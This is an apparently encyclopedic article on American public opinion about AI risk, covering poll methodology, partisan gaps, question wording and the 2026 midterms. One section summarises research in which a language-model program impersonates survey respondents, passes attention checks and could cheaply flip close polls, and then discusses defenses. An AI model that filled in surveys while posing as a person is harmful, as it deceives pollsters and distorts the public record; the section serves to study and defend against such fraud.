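# Public opinion and partisan divides on AI risk, and how strategists model their opponents' views

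## Background: AI risk as a political issue in the United States

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of American election campaigns in the mid-2020s, as chatbots spread into offices and schools and technology companies built data centers to run AI systems. Politicians, companies and campaign groups argue over what harm the technology may do, who should prevent it and who should pay. Each of the two main parties includes people who want strict rules and people who want few, and the parties have not split over these questions as they have over immigration. In a July 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI.

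Campaign strategists can guess most of what a voter thinks about immigration from the voter's party. The same guess is much less reliable for AI, and its reliability depends on which risk they have in mind, so their job is harder than usual. Some advocates of AI safety rules also care about the party divide because, if opposition to such rules became part of belonging to one party, every change of government would put the rules in danger.

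### What people mean by AI risk

"AI risk" has no fixed meaning in polls or speeches. The most familiar sense is job loss, in which employers replace workers with software or hire fewer of them. The term also covers harm to children, including chatbots that give minors dangerous advice and damage to learning. Privacy is another widespread worry. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Energy use is mostly a local concern about data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and water. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 72% of people who opposed having a data center nearby cited electricity costs, 64% cited water and 41% cited noise.

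Misuse means that a person does harm with an AI system that works as designed, for example by faking a recording of a candidate or cloning a voice for a phone scam. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which measured eight worries on a seven-point scale, found that people worried most about fakes that could manipulate an election, and far less about robots caring for the elderly. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers never meant to give it, and people cannot correct or stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Extinction is the worst outcome people connect with loss of control, though misuse could also cause it. YouGov (2025) asks how concerned people are about AI causing the end of the human race, and a respondent might answer with either a runaway machine or an engineered virus in mind.

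Some lists of AI risks are longer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) adds inequality and authoritarian control in its review of earlier surveys, and several pollsters ask about military use.

Republicans and Democrats differ much more on some AI risks than on others, and a single question about "AI risk" misses most of this variation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, this gap was 2 points among employed people asked whether they feared AI would make their own jobs obsolete, and 45 points on opposition to the military using AI to select targets.

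Which party is more concerned can depend on the harm in question. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about the effects of technology in general, Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about the environment (75% to 39%), while Republicans were more concerned about moral values (75% to 63%). These answers are only weak evidence of views on AI, since respondents may have been thinking of social media or television, but they are a good reason to doubt any claim that one party is simply more worried.

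### The main policy disputes

Different risks have produced different fights over policy, and several are going on at once:

- Preemption is a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules; as Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, recount, Congress rejected a moratorium on state rules almost unanimously, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them.
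- Politicians disagree over whether Washington should bind AI developers with strict rules, set broad principles for them or leave them to the market.
- Towns and states are arguing over whether to let companies build data centers and who should pay for the power, and Trump has attacked communities that block them, as TechRadar (2026) reported.
- Lawmakers who want to protect children from chatbots differ over how much to demand of the companies.
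- The armed forces' use of AI to select targets and to carry out surveillance has both supporters and opponents in Congress and among voters.
- For political advertisements that use AI-generated images or audio, the choices are a ban, a duty to disclose, or no federal rule.
- If AI destroys many jobs, the government could restrict automation, guarantee people work or pay everyone a universal basic income, and there is no agreement on which of these, if any, it should do.

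The Greek Courier (2026), reposting a March NBC News report, listed electricity bills, child safety and military use as the issues politicians had tried to address so far. The list did not include loss of control or extinction.

### Republicans, Democrats, independents and leaners

Of the two major parties, Trump's Republican Party is more conservative and the Democratic Party is more liberal. Neither has dues-paying members, as YouGov points out, so pollsters have to ask people their party. They usually ask first whether someone is a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else, then ask everyone who picked neither major party which one they lean toward. People who name a party only at the second question are called leaners.

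Asking independents which party they lean toward changes the party split a great deal. WCBM's *More voters say they're independent* reports that in 2025 Gallup found a record 45% of Americans calling themselves independents and 27% identifying with each party. After the follow-up question, YouGov has about 40% on each side and 20% who lean to neither. In Pew Research Center's *Party affiliation*, 8% lean to neither, partly because that survey has no "no lean" option and people who lean to neither party have to skip the question. Some other pollsters offer the option, and more people choose it. The AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group that runs its own polls, presses people with the words "If you had to choose."

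Pollsters also disagree about how to report leaners. Pew counts them with their party because they vote and think much as its other supporters do. YouGov agrees about the resemblance but usually reports independents separately. Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, argues that the resemblance holds only within one election, and that over several elections leaners desert their party more often than people who identify with it. Both claims can be true, so someone who wants to know what Republicans think this month loses little by including leaners, but anyone looking for voters to win over before the next election has good reason to keep them separate.

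Counting leaners as partisans also affects the partisan gap. YouGov found that 92% of Democratic leaners strongly disapproved of Trump's performance as president, compared with 93% of strong Democrats. Among Republicans, 37% of leaners strongly approved, compared with 68% of strong Republicans. Adding leaners to both parties would therefore moderate the Republican figure more than the Democratic one, at least on questions closely tied to Trump.

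Counting leaners as party members also leaves few independents to study. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 115 of 1,330 respondents remain independents under this method, so any figure for that group has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Other pollsters avoid the problem by grouping people by their vote. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a poll that compares 2024 Kamala Harris voters with Trump voters. Trump voters and Republicans overlap heavily, but Trump voters include some independents and exclude Republicans who did not vote.

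### Concern, preference, trust and salience

People who write about opinion on AI often fail to distinguish between concern, policy preference, trust and salience. Concern is how worried people are about a harm. Policy preference is what they want done about it. Trust is whether they believe that whoever would regulate AI, such as a federal agency, a governor or a party, would do it well. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. For example, a voter can be frightened of AI and want a strict law, but distrust the administration that would write it and base their vote on grocery prices instead.

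Republicans and Democrats differ more on regulating AI than on how concerned they are about it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans holding that view.

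Public preferences about who should act on AI depend heavily on the choices a poll offers. When Annenberg offered only the federal government and the states, 52% of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure. When Fox News gave voters a longer list in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Campaigners on either side of the preemption fight could cite one of these two polls in support of their position.

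Of Americans' views on AI, trust in the government to regulate it has changed fastest. Between Pew surveys in 2024 and February 2026, the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from a Democrat to Trump between the surveys, though two surveys cannot rule out others. The rise among Democrats is not evidence that they have turned against regulation.

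Neither party has a secure lead in public trust on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that by September Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll.

Alarming poll results most often mislead about salience, or how much priority voters give an issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain attributes this gap to the danger staying theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and says opinion could then move very quickly. This forecast is plausible,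 but a low ranking in June 2026 is weak evidence about what voters would do after a disaster.

Pollsters measure an issue's importance to the public in several ways, and the results vary. Gallup (2026) asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Fox News (2026) asked about a series of worries in March and found 66% of respondents extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation and 69% about gun violence. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, the firm of Democratic data analyst David Shor, ranked AI above guns, climate change and abortion. Fox News and Blue Rose differ on whether AI ranks above guns, but neither puts it near the cost of living.

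### Strategists and their opponent models

A strategist here is anyone who plans how to win or block an AI policy. Advocacy groups do this for a cause, and AI companies do it through lobbyists. Super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, mostly buy advertising. Party pollsters advise campaigns, and some work with pollsters from the other party, as the Democratic and Republican firms that jointly run the Fox News polls do. Officials and their staff are also strategists. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of the senior congressional staffers surveyed put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. The staffers seem to have judged voters' priorities about right on this point.

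Strategists often collect their own evidence, and it tends to fit their purposes. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), which the clean-energy group produced with Blue Rose Research, found that voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16. The finding may well be correct, but it is what the group would hope to find, so a rival should read the survey question before basing plans on it.

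Every strategist also works from an opponent model, a set of assumptions about the other side, though many never write it down. A useful model has to cover the opponents' beliefs, aims, internal divisions and likely responses, and a gap in any of these can cause a plan to fail.

Suppose some parents want the town to close the street outside a school to cars each morning, and the shopkeepers on the street object. The parents assume the shopkeepers are worried about customer parking, so they arrange free spaces around the corner and announce the deal at a public meeting. The shopkeepers keep fighting the plan because they need the street for early deliveries. Two of them had no morning deliveries and privately liked the plan, but nobody had spoken to them, and after the meeting they side with their neighbors. The parents knew the shopkeepers opposed them, but they had the reason wrong, did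 not know the group was divided, and did not consider how the shopkeepers would react to the announcement.

The same gaps can appear in AI policy. In the POLITICO Poll (2026), only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, but an advocate of state AI laws who hears Trump call for deregulation may conclude that Republicans want no rules. Republicans also opposed a local data center by a net 43 points in a poll that TechRadar cited in August 2026, even as Trump berated the communities that refused them. Sanders and Schneier had suggested in March that this local opposition could grow into a national movement and divide Trump's coalition. Their suggestion is a guess about how the other side's supporters will respond, and it goes well beyond what a poll can establish.

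Polls measure divisions among voters well and voters' beliefs fairly well. They are much less useful for learning what party leaders and company executives want, or how those people will react to a move that nobody has made yet. To judge those things, a strategist has to rely on what opponents have done before, who pays them and what they stand to lose.

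## How polls measure opinion on AI risk, and how they mislead

A pollster asking about AI has to decide whom to survey, how to reach them, how to weight their answers, how to word the questions and which answers to offer. Any of these decisions can change a result by more than the difference between Republicans and Democrats. They probably affect polls about AI more than polls on most subjects, because many people have not yet made up their minds about AI and rely on cues in the question.

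### Adults, registered voters or likely voters

A poll of all adults suits anyone who wants to know what the country thinks, since AI affects people whether or not they vote. Campaigners care more about voters. Registered voters are easy to define, but many of them don't vote, especially in midterms, so near an election pollsters try to identify those who will, which involves some guessing. For *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026), YouGov asked people how closely they followed news about candidates, how often they voted in midterms and how likely they were to vote in November, then gave the likelier voters slightly more weight.

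The survey company Verasight instead checks its respondents against voter files, which record who voted in past elections. In Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), 59% of people who voted in the 2024 general election wanted significant government regulation of AI, compared with 50% of registered voters who did not vote. Among primary voters the figure was 71%. Verasight infers that polls of the general public may understate the pressure on politicians. That seems right on average, but the 71% combines both parties' primaries, so support among the primary voters a Republican legislator faces could be much lower.

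### Probability panels, opt-in samples and weighting

Pollsters recruit a probability panel by random sampling, so nearly everyone has a known chance of being asked. AP-NORC (2026), the polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, uses one called AmeriSpeak. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered to take online polls. Random recruitment is slow and expensive, but it gives a statistical reason to think the sample resembles the country. Opt-in samples are cheap, so a pollster can afford to interview more people from each party and repeat the poll every week, but they lack the random sampling that a margin of error assumes. Narrative Strategies (2026), a communications firm, acknowledges that a margin of error does not strictly apply to its own sample and offers a "comparable estimate" of 3 points.

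Most people refuse surveys of either kind, so pollsters weight the answers afterwards. If people without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 50% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025) adds several more variables, including the party each panelist named around November 8, 2024. Using an old answer is sensible because people can change parties. If some Republicans stop calling themselves Republicans during a bad month for the party, weighting by current answers would hide that change by correcting for it as if the sample had too few Republicans.

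Weighting corrects only for the variables the pollster weights on, which is a particular problem for polls about AI. People who fill in online surveys for small rewards may well be more comfortable with software than other people of the same age, education and politics. Weighting on the variables in these lists would not remove that difference.

### Sampling error in party subgroups

Even a perfect random sample has error, and the error is much larger for a party than for the whole poll. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share near 50%, that is 3.1 points. If 330 of the 1,000 are Republicans and 330 are Democrats, each party's share has a margin of about 5.4 points. The gap between the parties includes both errors, so its margin is √(5.4² + 5.4²), or about 7.6 points.

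Weighting increases sampling error because a few people with heavy weights can swing the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the survey multiply the variance. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 interviews are only as precise as 667 from a simple random sample. Margins of error grow by the square root of 1.5, so the margin on the partisan gap rises from 7.6 points to about 9.3.

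A design effect of 1.5 is ordinary. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo give a margin of error of 3.84 points for 1,000 people, which implies a design effect of almost exactly 1.5. So does the 10.1-point margin for a group of 144 voters in Pew Research Center's *Midterm election preferences of the 2026 typology groups* (2026). Other pollsters leave the design effect out. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) gives 2.9 points for 1,100 people, about the margin for a simple random sample of that size. Emerson's margin is therefore smaller mostly because it omits the design effect. Emerson does warn readers that its subgroup results are less precise.

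Many reported gaps between the parties are too small for the poll's sample size to establish. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a web survey of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. If each party supplied about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that 7-point gap is roughly 8 points, so the poll cannot show that the parties differ. The gap in Verasight's poll of 2,840 people is more reliable, with 65% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanting significant regulation.

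Claims that a partisan gap has widened or narrowed need even more evidence. If two polls each survey 1,000 people and have design effects of 1.5, the gap must change by about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. To measure the gap in a single poll to within 5 points, a pollster would need to survey about 1,150 Republicans and 1,150 Democrats.

Divisions within a party are even harder to measure. Puck (2026), a news outlet, asked 418 Republicans and Republican leaners whether they primarily supported Trump or the party; 44% said Trump and 48% said the party. A strategist comparing the two camps on AI would have at most about 200 people in each, and a margin of error of about 10 points on the difference, before accounting for weighting. To estimate opinion in states and districts, pollsters use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which combines a national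 survey with census counts.

### Question wording

A poll's margin of error covers only random sampling error. It does not include error from the question itself, which can be several times larger.

Three polls on how strictly to govern AI offered different choices and got different results. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, asked voters to choose between government regulation and leaving AI to the free market, and regulation won by 64% to 26%. Verasight offered three levels of regulation, and 57% chose significant, 34% some and 9% minimal. In *Trump and AI*, people chose between the words "safety" and "innovation," with no further explanation, and safety won by 76% to 12%. An advocate of strict rules could add Verasight's top two answers and accurately say that 91% of voters want AI regulated, while an opponent could accurately say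 that 43% do not want significant regulation. Rasmussen's question is the most useful for predicting an argument between politicians, because it at least gives a reason to oppose regulation.

Opposition to data centers also depends on how close they would be. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A company that relied on the national result when choosing a site would underestimate local opposition.

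Wording also affects who counts as a Republican or a Democrat. The AI Policy Institute presses people who name neither party to choose one. Puck asked a similar group which party they agreed with more often, and a third chose "both equally often" or "unsure." The Institute and Puck could therefore interview the same people, get the same answers about AI and publish different partisan gaps.

Agree-or-disagree questions have a different weakness. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or to get the survey over with, which researchers call agreement bias. Verasight found that 78% agreed that AI would increase unemployment and 51% agreed that it would improve their daily life. If agreement bias inflated both figures by a few points, a large majority would still expect more unemployment, but only a minority would expect AI to improve their daily life. The usual remedy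 is to make people choose between two opposite statements, as Rasmussen did. Researchers have generally found agreement bias strongest among people with less schooling, so it does not explain why college graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to agree that AI would improve their lives (59% to 44%), and the true gap may be larger.

### "Don't know," one-sided arguments and question order

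When a pollster leaves out "don't know," people with no opinion have to give one, which can make a party look far more settled than it is. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises Republican approval to 69%. Leaving out the option can still be reasonable, because a ballot has no "don't know" either, and some people who say they are unsure do lean one way.

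The lack of a "don't know" option does not explain every difference between polls. In Verasight's published results, which include no "don't know," 48% said the benefits of AI outweighed the harms and 52% said the reverse. A few weeks earlier, NBC News had asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question by phone and online, and the Washington Times (2026) reported the result as 34% for benefits and 57% for costs. If Verasight had only made undecided people choose a side, both of its figures should have been higher than NBC's, but its figure for harms was lower. Verasight also let people say "somewhat," which makes a favorable answer easier to give, and its online panel may like AI more than people who answer the phone. The results do not show how much each of these differences matters.

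Some pollsters give respondents one side's argument before asking for their view. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, found that 29% of voters viewed data centers favorably and 48% unfavorably when asked directly. It also read voters a statement about how modern data centers recycle water, and concluded that education was a powerful and growing means of changing minds. This method measures how people react to one side's case when nobody rebuts it. The results can help someone write an advertisement, but voters will also see advertisements from opponents.

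Question order also affects answers, but this is harder to notice. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo asked voters what was most responsible for higher fuel and utility prices. Some questions later, they asked whether voters would support an AI data center in their community, then whether they would support a nationwide ban, and then whether AI would do more to help or harm humanity. Respondents had therefore just been thinking about data centers when they reached the question about humanity. A poll that opened with medical research might well get a more optimistic answer. Pollsters can shuffle the order of questions or answers for each person, as Puck did with the names of the parties, but this spreads the effect evenly across the sample without removing it.

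### Sponsors

Whoever pays for a poll chooses the subject, usually approves the wording, and can keep a disappointing result private. The sponsor's influence is often clear from the topic alone. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), published by a manufacturing group, found that 73% of voters wanted data center projects to maximize job growth by using American-made materials. Few people object to jobs and domestic materials when no price is mentioned.

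After the midterms, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that voters preferred the progressive position to the conservative one by double digits on AI and other issues. Navigator is a progressive pollster and wrote both positions, and a conservative pollster would have written the conservative one differently.

Climate Power's post-election claim shows how to check a sponsor's poll number against another source. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), the group said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers weak support for this claim. It reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, but about three-quarters of all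 voters opposed one and Democrats won the election comfortably, so most opponents would have backed Democrats even if data centers had changed no votes.

Sponsored polls can still be good. One of the most informative experiments on how much data centers mattered in the midterms came from a survey OpenAI paid for.

### Did AI decide votes in 2026? 56% or 1%

In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in how they voted for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his own post-election polling, AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

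NBC asked voters to rate issues one at a time. Lundry lists the shares who called each a crucial or major factor: 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centers. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. Buchanan's phrases "bottom option" and "what drove their vote" suggest a list from which each person picked one answer, so the shares could not total more than 100%. Even the top issue can get a small share on such a list. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), inflation and the economy led all other concerns with 23%.

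Question format could explain nearly all of the 55-point gap between the NBC and Cygnal results. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot.ai interviewed 1,952 registered voters just before the election, and 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked the issue 14th of 15. When TrueDot asked a random half of the same sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, 57% answered "a lot" or "some," a difference of 54 points.

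TrueDot first asked the other half of its sample whether data centers had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. The 24-point drop is far too large to be chance, since the sampling error on the difference is only about 4 points before weighting. Lundry's interpretation is that people asked how much something mattered will say it mattered at least a little, but many will say it didn't matter if they are first given that option.

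| Poll | What respondents did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half | Said how much data centers influenced their vote ("a lot" or "some") | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | Rated AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half | Could first say data centers had no influence | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | Rated AI data centers "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC exit poll | Rated AI and data centers "crucial" | 23% |
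| TrueDot, whole sample | Named the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal | Named what drove their vote | 1% |

The polls agree fairly well on comparable answers. In both the NBC and AP polls, about a quarter of voters called the issue crucial. NBC's headline figure is higher because it adds the 33% who said "major." CBS also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, since American networks have long shared exit polls.

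The questions also differed slightly in subject. NBC combined AI with data centers, while Buchanan mentioned only AI. Someone angry about a proposed data center but indifferent to chatbots would count toward NBC's figure but perhaps not Cygnal's. This might explain why Cygnal got 1% while TrueDot and NBC's October poll got 3%.

Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects to using the 3% to dismiss the issue. Britschgi argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, and that a voter who thinks this way will pick "cost of living" from a list. This is a fair criticism of single-choice questions, which tend to record overlapping worries only under the broadest one. But the argument also makes it nearly impossible to disprove that data centers influence votes, because any vote about prices could be counted as partly a vote about data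 centers.

Respondents also can't choose an issue that is missing from the list. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) reports four rounds of a question about priorities for Congress. Government corruption was not an option in one round, but at least 27% made it their first or second choice in each of the other three. A ranking method called maxdiff avoids some of these problems by showing people small sets of issues and having them pick the most important in each. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used maxdiff in March and found that AI ranked 30th of 40 issues but was rising faster than any other. A single-choice question would have shown close to zero people choosing AI and might have missed the rise.

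None of these formats measures whether AI changed anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat can truthfully call data centers crucial but would have voted Democratic anyway. A campaign can use the ratings to estimate how many people a bad position might annoy, while the single-choice results suggest what to put first in an advertisement. The cost of living led the single-choice results in November 2026, and it also led when *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters what had motivated them. But a candidate who ignored AI because of Cygnal's 1% would have misread the firm's findings. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Mills reports, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

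### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls in 2026 also disagreed about which party voters preferred to handle AI. In NBC's March survey, 20% said Republicans were better on the issue and 19% said Democrats. Another 33% said neither party was adequate, and 24% saw little difference between them. In a sample of 1,000, the margin of error on a lead between shares that small is nearly 4 points, so the one-point Republican lead doesn't show that voters preferred either party.

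Only 39% of respondents in the NBC poll named a party, whereas nearly everyone did in the Fox News poll in April. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from late September, falls in between, with Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion. People have to be fairly determined to volunteer an answer, so if Quinnipiac had offered "no difference" as an option, the two parties' shares would surely have been lower.

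Answer options can explain how many people choose a party, but they do not as easily explain which party leads. Something else must account for the disagreement among polls in September, when Rothschild reported a small Republican lead in the New York Times/Siena poll, Rasmussen reported a significant Democratic advantage among likely voters, and Quinnipiac had Democrats up by 13 points. If the Siena and Quinnipiac polls each had around 1,000 respondents, chance might produce a gap of about 9 points between their leads, but the actual gap was more than 13.

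The Quinnipiac question may have picked up the general mood toward the parties. Respondents compared the parties on seven issues, and Democrats led on every one. Their 13-point lead on AI was almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House. A voter who has just chosen Democrats on health care and the cost of living may choose them again on an issue they know little about. Asking about AI early, or apart from other issues, would reduce this risk.

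On balance, the September evidence favors the Democrats, especially since Rasmussen's polls have often been more favorable to Republicans than other firms' polls, but the split is only two polls to one. A Democratic strategist would be unwise to treat AI as an issue the party owns, because most voters in March would not name either party and the later lead may have come from Trump's unpopularity.

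### Survey answers written by AI

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that pollsters can no longer assume a person answered their questions. Westwood built a program that used a language model to fill in online surveys while posing as a person of a given age, education and political outlook. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, costing about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls taken before the 2024 election.

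A small number of fake respondents can reverse a close poll. If one candidate leads by 50% to 48% in a poll of 1,000 people, the lead is 20 people, and 21 fakes who all favor the other candidate will reverse it. Lopsided results are much harder to overturn. Turning Rasmussen's 64% to 26% result for regulation into a tie would take about 400 fakes added to roughly 1,100 real respondents. The partisan gap is more fragile because each party's sample is small. Adding 30 fake Republicans who all give the same answer to 330 real ones could move the Republican share by as much as 8 points.

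People who fake survey responses for the reward money don't particularly want to change the result, so their programs would more likely give plausible, middling answers. If those answers varied little by stated party, the measured partisan gap would shrink. Westwood showed that such fraud is cheap and hard to catch, but not how common it is.

Attention checks were the standard defense, and some pollsters still rely on them. *Trump and AI* includes them in its weighting. Checking identity is now more useful. Verasight matches respondents against voter files, which makes it difficult to invent a voter, though a real voter can still paste the questions into a chatbot. A probability panel is harder to fill with fake respondents because people cannot sign themselves up. Pollsters with long-standing panels can also compare a person's new answers with those they gave years ago. The most robust approach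 is to use several channels. For its 2025 Voter Poll, the survey firm SSRS combined mailed invitations, phone and text interviews, its own probability panel, verified opt-in respondents and in-person interviews at polling places. This gave SSRS a chance to notice if online answers differed from those given in person.

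## What Republicans and Democrats think about AI risk

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more likely to give the worried answer on most questions for which pollsters published results by party, usually by 10 to 30 points. Even so, more than 60% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation in each of three autumn polls on the subject.

### General concern

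Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the first survey, 31% of Democrats and 37% of all adults were more concerned, which implies a Republican share somewhere in the low or mid-40s. By 2023, the share had risen to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned.

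The parties' levels of concern about AI converged in 2025, after rising 5 points among Democrats and falling 9 among Republicans over two years. That shift is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the 2025 gap is only about 3 points before weighting.

Four months later, the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found the parties nearly tied on risk. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale. The parties also agreed about benefits, with about 76% of each expecting AI to be at least somewhat beneficial to society. The report's opening summary gives 84.2% as the Republican figure for benefits, but the detailed tables add up to 75.6%. The higher number is the same as the Republican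 figure for risks and looks like a copying error, so the summary shows a partisan gap that does not exist. The university collected the responses in October 2025 and published the results in June 2026, so they predate most of that year's arguments about AI.

A partisan gap reopened in 2026, with Democrats now more negative about AI than Republicans. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavorably (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). In September, Trump's 2024 voters viewed AI favorably by 50% to 44%, while Harris voters viewed it unfavorably by 59% to 39% (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). In October, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI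 is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

The question most like Pew's is in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also let people choose an equal mix of positive and negative feelings. In that October survey, 46% of Democrats, 39% of independents and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 12 points, compared with 1 point in Pew's survey sixteen months earlier. The questions are too different to subtract one gap from the other, but these four polls from 2026, by three organizations, all found Democrats or Harris voters more negative, so the direction of the gap is fairly secure.

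Republicans warmed to AI relative to Democrats while the country as a whole turned against it. Boudreau found that AI's net favorability among all adults fell from +8 to −9 between September and December 2025. In May, Axios reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. People remember their past opinions poorly, so these figures are better evidence of how the parties felt in May than of how much their views had changed.

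### Particular harms

The partisan gap varies widely by harm. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various outcomes. Majorities of both parties said yes for AI hacking into secure computer systems and for the loss of many jobs. Among Democrats, 68% saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI's help, compared with 55% of Republicans. For economic inequality, the figures were 66% and 36%. The parties disagreed about inequality long before chatbots, so much of that 30-point gap probably has little to do with AI.

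Polls differ on whether there is a partisan gap in how people see AI's threat to their own jobs. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. But the gap was only 2 points in Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked employed people about their jobs becoming obsolete.

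Question wording may explain part of this, since a waiter can fear losing shifts without thinking that restaurants will stop needing waiters. The samples are also small. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 people, many of whom had no job, so the margin of error on its 18-point gap is around 9 or 10 points. Democrats probably worry somewhat more about their own work, but a campaign would have to run its own survey to find out how much more.

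### Regulation

Support for regulation grew in both parties between the winter and the midterms. In the winter, Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported that 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the same in an October survey by the University of Southern California (USC). USC surveyed 2,980 people from a nationally representative panel.

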